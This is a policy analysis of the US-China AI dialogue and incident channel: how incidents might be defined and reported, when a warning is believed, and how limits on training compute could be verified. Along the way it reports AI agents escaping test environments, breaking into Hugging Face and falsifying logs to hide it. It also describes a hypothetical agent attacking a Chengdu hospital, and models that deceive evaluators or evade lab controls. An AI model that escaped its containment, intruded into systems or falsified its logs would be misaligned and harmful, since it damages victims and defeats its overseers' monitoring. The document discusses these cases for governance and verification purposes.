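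The newsletter aisafetychina wrote in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials thought the talks would also give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Any government would want such insight, but a Chinese official who read the article would have had a reason to share less in the talks.

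Bessent and He Lifeng led the first session in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks. China's Ministry of Commerce said the session took place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The session was apparently brief. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved on the Chinese side who said that time had been very short and that the two governments planned to take up specific issues in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The presidents endorsed the dialogue and the channel later that week.

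### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

| Subject | White House fact sheet | Chinese account, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | AI |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |
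| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The American wording comes from *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese wording comes from *Urgent* (Xinhua, 2026).

Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the American term. China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question further, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This response resembles Washington's in 1979, when it "acknowledged" a Chinese position on Taiwan without accepting it. In November, Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting still used "AI".

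The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) as its new name for AI, so in its usage the two terms cover the same systems. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and a program does not need to be that capable to damage a hospital's network. An American official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the program responsible was too ordinary to count as SI. The argument would be weak, because the White House itself introduced the term to replace "AI".

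The word "related" in Xinhua's version could cause more trouble. If a criminal uses a chatbot to help write a virus, the attack is related to AI, but the AI has not malfunctioned. A Chinese official could expect a warning about such an attack while an American official thinks the channel is only for AI malfunctions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's text, as The Straits Times quoted it, has only "AI incidents", so Beijing may not intend the broader meaning.

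The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Guo called it an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone and wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Chinese negotiators may therefore see a bilateral rule as a basis for global rules, while the Americans are determined to keep it bilateral.

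### The session planned for 27 November

In mid-November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had formally confirmed 27 November for the next session. Officials had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person. The date was surprising because it was the day after Thanksgiving, when many American officials are on holiday.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the session took place, and neither government has announced a cancellation. The Shenzhen summit might have served as the November session, since Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. But five days after the summit, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as due that month, in a photo caption above Abiri's (2026) article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*.

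The lack of an announcement is some evidence that the November session did not happen on time. *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held two days of farm trade talks in Beijing that same week, and that the Commerce Ministry announced them the day after they ended. The ministry had also announced the September AI session within days. Officials may have postponed the November session until the G20 summit in Miami, or they may have met without announcing it.

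Accounts differ even on the deadline for the next session. United Daily News reported that the negotiators had agreed to meet again in the fourth quarter of 2026. Both governments' published texts set an earlier deadline, so a mid-December session would be late under those texts despite falling within the fourth quarter.

The two sides have suggested overlapping agendas. Bessent expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Abiri also thought the talks should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two governments to agree first on what a major risk is, because they cannot coordinate without doing so, and then on rules for reporting incidents. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council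 official, told a panel reported by VOA that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could produce.

### From detection to a reply

For the channel to work, a warning has to get through six steps, most of which the two governments have not publicly discussed.

| Step | What the governments have publicly agreed | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A company detects an incident | Nothing | Better monitoring by the companies |
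| The company tells its government | Nothing | Reporting rules in each country |
| Officials decide whether it is serious enough | The channel is for "incidents" | Thresholds based on unauthorised access, harm or loss of control |
| A message goes to the other government | There will be a channel | Technical staff, deadlines and consequences for failing to report |
| The other government judges whether it was an attack | Nothing | Passing the gravest cases to the presidents |
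| A reply follows | Nothing | Nothing specific |

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, and the hospital's patient records become unavailable. Parts of this have already happened. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal. VOA reported that in 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

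An AI company may not be the first to notice an attack by its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack of 11–13 July on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. To improve their monitoring, six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The controls are meant to stop models from entering digital systems unexpectedly.

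Such controls do not help with models that anyone can download, which include many of the leading Chinese ones. If someone in a third country runs an agent on a downloaded Chinese model and the agent enters an American power network, the developer in China cannot see the intrusion and so cannot report it.

A company that does know about an incident has reasons to keep quiet, such as the risk of lawsuits or a fall in its share price. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might move slowly and that California could act first. A state law could require companies to report incidents to California officials, but a federal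 official would still have to warn the Chinese government.

The delays add up. Suppose the agent enters the hospital's network at midnight in Chengdu, and Chinese national officials hear of the breakdown at 3 am. The company discovers its agent's role at 8 am, much sooner than in the Hugging Face case, where detection took days. Its lawyers take four hours to approve a report, and American officials take three more to decide that the incident is serious enough to warn Beijing. The warning arrives at 3 pm, after Chinese officials have spent twelve hours trying to work out who attacked them.

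Neither government has named the office that would receive the warning. Triolo thought it would need technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. According to EconoTimes, Bessent has described the channel mainly as a way for each government to warn the other about its own models. In this example, however, Beijing needs to ask a question before Washington has anything to report. The September texts mention only a "communication channel", so they do not rule out such questions, but officials who expect to send warnings may not be ready to answer questions.

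Neither text requires the other side to reply. Chinese officials have left American military calls unanswered for hours, days and months, and messages on an AI channel could easily go unanswered too. A first reply could be useful even if it only confirmed that the message had arrived, stated whether the agent was still active and named a technician to call.

### What counts as an incident

Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. American and Chinese officials have not said. Stan reported that the Americans proposed alerts before the September summit for incidents that threaten national security, but "national security" is hardly easier to define.

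Three American specialists gave VOA more specific answers. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson described two kinds of incident: an accident or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and a deliberate attack using AI. The table applies their descriptions to four cases.

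| Case | Triolo: unauthorised access | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under test enters a foreign government website and damages nothing | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent under test shuts down a foreign hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals use AI to write a virus that cuts off a city's power | No, unless an agent acts on its own | Yes | Yes |
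| A model evades its controls inside a laboratory and reaches nothing outside | No | No | Yes |

All three would report the hospital case, so the governments could start there. The laboratory case is harder. Companies often see unexpected behaviour, and a government that reported all of it would bury the important messages and reveal a lot about its companies' research. But if governments had to report only incidents that caused harm, they could wait until after the damage, when the victim already suspects an attack. A sensible compromise might be to require a warning whenever an agent enters a system that hospitals, power companies or other essential services in the other country depend on, even if it causes no damage.

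Chinese and American scholars have been trying to agree on terms for some time. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has called for common terms for AI risks. Scholars at Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have compiled a joint glossary. The glossary gives officials a starting point, but it does not settle who must call whom. Two governments could accept the same definition of "loss of control" and still disagree about whether it had happened in Chengdu, because one has the agent's records and the other only the hospital's.

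### A warning that looks like a confession or a trick

The Chinese investigators in Chengdu find deleted logs and traffic from rented servers in Singapore, traces similar to those an American intelligence agency might leave. Even if the investigators correctly identify the company's agent, they cannot tell from the network whether someone ordered it to enter.

Washington tells Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. An attacker could send the same message, so how much it should reassure Beijing depends on how often governments send such messages after attacks and after accidents. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such intrusions, 300 are deliberate and 700 are accidents. Attackers falsely report an accident in 20% of the deliberate cases, which produces 60 messages. Governments responsible for real accidents manage to notify the victim in 60% of cases, which produces 420. Only 60 of the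 480 messages come from attackers, so receiving one lowers the chance that the intrusion was deliberate from 30% to about 13%.

Now suppose companies rarely notice their accidents quickly enough, so governments warn the victim after only 10% of them. There would then be 70 honest warnings and still 60 false ones.

| What the victim knows | Chance of an attack if governments report 60% of accidents | The same, if they report 10% |
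|---|---|---|
| An intrusion has happened | 30% | 30% |
| A warning has arrived | 13% | 46% |
| No warning has arrived | 46% | 28% |

In the second case, an honest warning makes the victim more suspicious. The percentages are invented, but in general a warning reassures only if governments are more likely to send one after an accident than after an attack. Good detection and reporting inside each country therefore matter more than the telephone line, and opening the line before they exist could do harm.

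The sender can also include information an attacker would not want to give, such as the addresses of the agent's servers, the passwords it stole and instructions for shutting it out. If attackers would send such a detailed warning only 2% of the time, 6 of the 300 attacks would come with a false one. Even if governments reported only 10% of accidents, 70 of the 76 detailed warnings would be honest, and the chance that a detailed warning came from an attacker would fall to 8%.

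But detailed warnings require each side to give up secrets. The American company would reveal how its agent works, and the hospital's answer would show what Chinese defenders can and cannot see. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Export controls could also hinder warnings. Beijing has proposed controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). If such a tool got into an American power network, its Chinese developer might need a licence before telling the Americans how to stop it. An emergency exemption would solve this.

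American officials may also hesitate because sending a warning would mean admitting that an American program damaged a hospital. Beijing could publish the message, demand compensation or cite it as proof of recklessness. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that a warning is not an admission of fault and that neither will publish one without the other's consent. The old US-Soviet consultative commission had a similar rule on publication. But the matter would be hard to keep private once doctors and patients knew that the hospital's computers had failed, and Chinese leaders would face pressure to say who was responsible.

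### The tie to the trade talks

Linking AI to the trade talks helped start the dialogue. Bessent and He already met regularly, and both can reach their presidents. They held an AI session in September without first creating a new institution or settling which ministries should attend. Both governments also want the trade talks to continue, which gives them a reason to stay in the AI dialogue.

The same link could bring back the problem of Geneva. Bessent, the lead American negotiator on AI safety, left chip controls out of his September proposal, but the ministry he negotiates with, China's Ministry of Commerce, issues its own export controls and regularly protests against America's. On 1 December the ministry listed recent American measures that it said departed from the presidents' "important consensus", according to the World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States.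 The list included the November rule on renting computing power and sanctions that Bessent's own department, the Treasury, had imposed on Chinese AI start-ups and their investors over alleged theft of trade secrets.

Pressure to discuss chips may grow. A News reports that the latest American restrictions have slowed the development of some Chinese models, and on 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain". In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommended that the two governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This is good advice for the Americans too, because if they offered chips in return for incident reports, Beijing would learn that it could demand concessions in exchange for warnings.

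Complete separation has drawbacks, however. Some Chinese officials may attend the AI talks mainly because they hope to influence export controls, and they may lose interest if the subject never comes up. A channel run by technicians with no access to senior officials would also be little help in a grave incident. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both presidents.

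The two governments could keep Bessent and He in charge of the dialogue but give the channel to a permanent office in each country, with technical staff on duty at night and authority to confirm basic facts. The American and Russian centres for nuclear notices work roughly like this. The governments would also have to promise to keep the offices open during a trade dispute. Such a promise might not survive a serious quarrel, since Beijing cancelled military talks in 2022 to punish Washington over Taiwan, but it would make closing the offices harder to excuse. The September texts do not specify who should answer a call about the hospital if the trade truce lapses on 10 January and Bessent and He stop meeting.

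## Proposed limits on AI and how compliance could be checked

Abiri wants talks on what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because the incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks Trump and Xi could go further. In September 2026 he said that a deal on AI should win them both a Nobel peace prize and would be "like a one-page document", according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Even a one-page deal would have to define what each country was promising, and each would want a way to check that the other was complying.

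### Where the two countries' interests overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers read them in the original languages, picked out 430 passages and labelled each by the risk or kind of rule it discussed. They then rated the two countries' agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

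Agreement was strong on only two risks: unreliable systems, and users not being told enough about the systems they use. It was moderate on testing, registering models, and dangerous capabilities such as helping to build weapons. Even where both countries wanted tests, they had different tests in mind. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models would produce prohibited content, a category that included hazardous chemicals alongside gambling and pornography. American officials wanted to know how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than the internet already did. The two countries could therefore agree that every model must pass a chemical weapons test and still run quite different tests.

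The study also reflects policy as of early 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order on AI that Trump has since rescinded. Chinese guidance has changed too. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that the latest version of a national safety framework names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues found only some evidence of Chinese concern about models escaping human control.

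Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which joint work would be least dangerous for the countries involved. They considered verification methods, written protocols, shared infrastructure such as computing clusters, and tests of what models can do. For each, they asked whether cooperation could speed up AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage. They judged cooperation on verification research and protocols to be easier than on infrastructure or model tests, based on reasoning rather than experiment, and did not weigh the benefits. One protocol they suggested was a common definition of an AI incident, which the September texts lack.

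### Four possible commitments

The table ranks the main proposals from the least demanding to the most.

| Commitment | What each side reveals | What each side gives up | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange testing methods | Its tests, and sometimes what it fears | Very little | Yes, from what it receives |
| Test models before release | That it ran the tests, and perhaps the results | Some speed | Partly: a release is public, but a test is not |
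| Keep dangerous capabilities from non-state groups | How it protects its models | For China, free publication of its best models | Partly: anyone can see a published model, but not a stolen one |
| Limit training | Where its chips are and what they are doing | More capable models | Not reliably with today's methods |

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, want the dialogue to stay at the first level. Experts would share how they test models for hacking, weapons and dangerous errors, and neither government would make its precautions depend on the other's. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested topics for discussion, including how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test.

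Even this exchange can be sensitive. A test of whether a model makes false statements reveals little, but a test of whether it could shut down a power grid may require details of the grid. Techniques for getting a model's best performance in a test can also make the model more useful outside it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers have since built this technique into their products.

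A requirement to test models before release would build on existing rules. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China may have to file documents and pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators can inspect their training data. In the United States, an executive order provides for 30 days of voluntary government oversight before a model is released, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. A mutual promise would therefore require Washington to make a voluntary practice compulsory. Beijing would have to decide whether to cover models that a company uses only internally, since its binding rules apply to public services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a stricter check, in which an independent evaluator inside each company would have an employee's access while a model is in training. Neither government would likely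 accept an evaluator who reported to the other.

Both governments want to keep AI that could help build a biological weapon away from terrorists, but how much each would have to give up depends on the method. Preventing the theft of model files is in everyone's interest. A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would mainly affect China, because almost all Chinese models are free to download, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see such a demand as an attack on its competitiveness. The ban would also contradict American policy, since Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models of its own. Some analysts suggest a pledge to reduce malicious uses of AI, modelled on the 2015 agreement on cyber theft, according to The Business Times' *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push*. Compliance with a publication ban would at least be easier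 to check than compliance with the 2015 agreement, because anyone can see what a company has posted online.

### What a training limit would count

Negotiators could cap the number of operations, or individual calculations, that chips perform to train a model. One reference point is Biden's executive order, which required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order did not forbid larger models, and leading companies have probably passed that figure by now, so an actual cap might be higher.

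A chip of the class of Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice chips spend time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip performs

0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 million = 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips. A company with half as many could reach the same total in 180 days. A company with 750, roughly the limit for an overseas data centre under the chip rule of November 2026, would need more than ten years.

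Whether a model breaks the limit also depends on which operations count. After a model's main training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and software adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded. They may also train several smaller models and combine them. The table gives three cases in units of 10^26 operations, so anything above 1 breaks the limit.

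| What the company does | Only the largest run counts | Later reinforcement learning on the same model also counts | Every run behind the product counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 0.8, then reinforcement learning of 0.4 | 0.8, kept | 1.2, broken | 1.2, broken |
| Three models of 0.4 each, combined in one product | 0.4, kept | 0.4, kept | 1.2, broken |
| One run of 0.6, reinforcement learning of 0.3 and failed experiments of 0.2 | 0.6, kept | 0.9, kept | 1.1, broken |

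Even a rule that includes reinforcement learning could be disputed, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts, which is the same work chips do when they answer customers' questions. Suppose that in the first case three quarters of the 0.4 went into generating attempts and a quarter into adjusting the model. A company that counted only the adjustments would report a total of 0.9 and say it had stayed within the limit, while an inspector who counted everything would find 1.2.

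Distillation, training one model on another's answers, would cause a worse dispute. In September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese companies of systematically using distillation to extract data from American models. China's commerce ministry called the method standard in the industry. Suppose a Chinese company uses 0.2 to train a model on the answers of an American model that took 3. Washington might say that the Chinese model should count as 3.2. Beijing would reply that its company had used 0.2 and that nobody had agreed to count another company's work.

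The negotiators could settle these definitions in advance, unlike the SALT I negotiators, who failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile. But each extra rule covers more of a company's research, so the company has to disclose more of that research for anyone to check compliance.

### How inspectors could find a violation

Suppose the two governments agreed on a limit of 10^26 operations that counted all computation, and a company secretly exceeded it by 50% by running about 48,000 chips for 90 days. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must check both that the company has truthfully reported what its known chips did and that it has no hidden chips.

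A chip registry would help inspectors detect chips that had been moved to secret sites. It would list every advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and inspectors could check whether a random sample were where the registry said they were. If a country had registered a million chips and moved 48,000 of them to a secret site, inspectors checking 100 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. But the registry would miss chips that smugglers had brought in or that a domestic factory had never reported. It also wouldn't show whether a chip was training a model or running a shopping website.

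Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips and compare them with the registry, but they would see little of what the chips had done the month before. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors might also learn about the building's security and the weaknesses of its hardware. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, limited a similar risk by allowing only approved sensors of a set resolution. Governments could likewise agree on what inspectors may carry and record.

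Power use is harder to disguise. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 48,000 need about 34 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. If the company had declared only 32,000 chips, a meter in the data centre should read about 11 megawatts too high. But the company could declare all 48,000 and claim that a third were serving customers. Baker and colleagues list estimating a data centre's work from its power readings among the problems researchers still have to solve.

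Satellites can spot large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, so building a big secret data centre would risk detection. But they can't identify the program running inside, and they could miss chips spread over several ordinary sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Inspectors could use records made by the hardware itself to learn what the chips did. Security features in a chip could log its activity in a form that others can check without seeing the company's secrets. This could give the clearest view, but Beijing would have to trust logs from American-designed chips and Washington would have to trust logs from Huawei's. Some older chips might need replacing. Inspectors could instead attach devices to the cables between chips and compare the traffic with the company's reports. Both governments could examine these devices first,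 and some versions could be fitted to existing chips.

Inspectors could also repeat part of a reported training run. The company would hand over copies of the model from the start and end of one day, along with the data used that day. The inspectors would then repeat some of this training on computers both sides trusted. If they got a different result, the company's report would be false. This works only for runs the company has reported.

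Whistleblowers could reveal either kind of cheating, and a programme to protect and reward them needs no new technology. It is more likely to work when more people know about the cheating. If each engineer who knows about the secret run has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 engineers and 18% with 20. These figures assume that the engineers decide independently, but a government could silence all of them by threatening their families. Interviews with staff are also fallible, because staff may lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can look for all of these signs without the other side's permission, though they may be unable to publish what they find.

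Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually be confident of catching violations if they combined several methods. They also think violators will probably be able to evade the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper is based on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and developers have yet to build or test many of the devices it describes.

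It also covers only training that takes thousands of chips for months. Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained on biological data. A company could reach that in 90 days with 32 chips, which would fit in a single room. The methods above are therefore least useful for some of the models a terrorist might most want.

Even with good evidence, the governments could disagree about whether a company had complied. If inspectors know only that 32,000 chips ran for 90 days, the total is 0.75 × 10^26 operations at 30% utilisation and 1.25 × 10^26 at 50%, so they could not tell an honest company from a cheating one. The governments could instead limit chip-days, which inspectors could count directly. The limit in this case would be about 2.9 million chip-days, but each faster generation of chips could do more computation within it.

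### Is rivalry too strong for limits?

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, makes the most developed case against negotiating limits now in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, but thinks Beijing cares more about catching up with the United States, which he put about eight months ahead. He points out that leading thinkers in China's armed forces see arms control as a contest in which the strongest countries defend their lead. He therefore expects China to refuse any serious limit, or to accept one and break it, and thinks nobody could verify compliance.

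He proposes that the US keep talking to China, but only about safety, while tightening chip controls until the American lead in AI grows to 18 or 24 months. He argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it. In his view, the alternatives are to help China catch up and hope for the best, or to wait for a disaster to change Beijing's mind.

A wider lead could just as easily make an agreement less likely, because a country that is far behind has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it there. The Soviet Union signed SALT I only after it had caught up in missile numbers. Moscow did sign the hotline and test ban agreements of 1963 when it was still well behind, but McGuire attributes those to the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, so they are poor evidence that a lead alone would be enough.

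It is also unclear whether Washington could widen its lead. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, China Daily reported. McGuire would blame the narrowing on gaps in the controls, such as the overseas rentals that the November rule restricts. A 3% difference in benchmark scores may also understate the difference in what the models can do by a wide margin.

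David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, also doubts that compliance can be checked. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). That fairly describes a training limit today, but it is too sweeping for the smaller commitments, because a government doesn't need inspectors to receive a testing method or notice that a company has published a model.

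MacCarthy and Schonander reply to McGuire that the talks don't need to produce limits at all. They consider Biden and Xi's Lima statement on nuclear weapons a success because each side already wanted to keep humans in control and neither made concessions in return for the other's restraint. They would like more understandings like it. But these would demand as little as the Lima statement did, and a statement that nobody intended as a promise can later be treated as one, as Xi's remark about the Spratly Islands was.

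### Restraint and chip controls from the same country

Sullivan said that Beijing sees American proposals for limits as a trap, but he didn't mean this as a reason to give up. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he called the nuclear statement "a breaking of the seal" and said it had shown that the two countries could achieve something on AI.

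Beijing has reasons to suspect that AI safety proposals are meant to contain China. When Amodei called for a global slowdown on 12 September, he also wanted Washington to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China and stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Chinese state media called the slowdown a ploy. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China, according to a column in Jewish World Review. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more diplomatic, telling The Business Times that China hoped Washington would distinguish between governing AI and containing China's technology.

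The best American answer is that Amodei does not speak for the US government, and that Trump, who controls chip exports, rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed. An equal limit on training would also restrict American companies more at first, because China has access to only about a seventh as much computing power, by one estimate in Hindustan Times. But a Chinese official could reply that a future president might adopt the slowdown and keep the chip controls, which would leave China with a limit on its largest models and a shortage of chips for everything else.

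Verification could ease part of this conflict. Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could check how exported chips were used, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. China would get more chips in return for letting others monitor their use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports a dialogue but says Washington should reject any deal that trades looser chip controls for Chinese safety commitments. This objection is strongest when those commitments can't be checked. It would be weaker if the chips could reliably record how they had been used, but that technology isn't ready.

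### Slowing down

Trump has clearly rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in reply to Amodei. Sacks said on Fox News that China had "already rejected" one too, but he is an American adviser describing Beijing's position. Chinese state media's attacks on Amodei's proposal suggest the same, though the proposal also included tighter chip controls.

Opponents of a slowdown in each country expect the other country to exploit it. Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy" to watch Americans scare themselves into slowing down, according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in Geneva in 2024, similarly thought Beijing might let the United States wrestle with the dangers while Chinese companies sold their models around the world, according to WVIA's *How the last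 U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026).

These are good arguments against slowing down alone, but weaker ones against a limit that binds both countries, which is what supporters of an agreement want. A mutual limit needs verification, however, and governments have little reason to pay for it while they reject limits. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told Hindustan Times that the two countries might need "some accident or crisis" before they agreed on concrete joint steps. McGuire lists the same possibility and considers waiting for it irresponsible.

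### Talking in order to learn

Some former officials favor talks with China even if they produce no agreement. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, said dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are.

Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor's *Debatable* that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. That risk is real if engineers discuss how their models work, but much smaller if they compare published tests or agree on what counts as an incident. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited information about incidents, including cases that are already public.

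Talks can also correct a wrong idea of why the other side disagrees. Center thought that in 2024 the Chinese had chosen not to take AI's dangers seriously and had sought an advantage instead. Chan offers a more innocent explanation for some of their indifference. American companies use AI to build better AI, which makes losing control of it seem close. Chinese companies have less computing power and think such a loss of control is a long way off, and Chinese leaders worry more about AI helping to start a mass movement against the Communist Party. Each account could be true of some officials. Center told WVIA that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders discuss them more openly.

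The two governments could research verification together without settling any of these arguments. Bucknall and colleagues found that verification research is one of the safer subjects for rivals to share, provided that neither side can hide a flaw in the tools and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to look for flaws. American and Chinese engineers could start with a small group of chips that don't belong to either country's leading companies, and test whether one team can detect the other exceeding an agreed limit.
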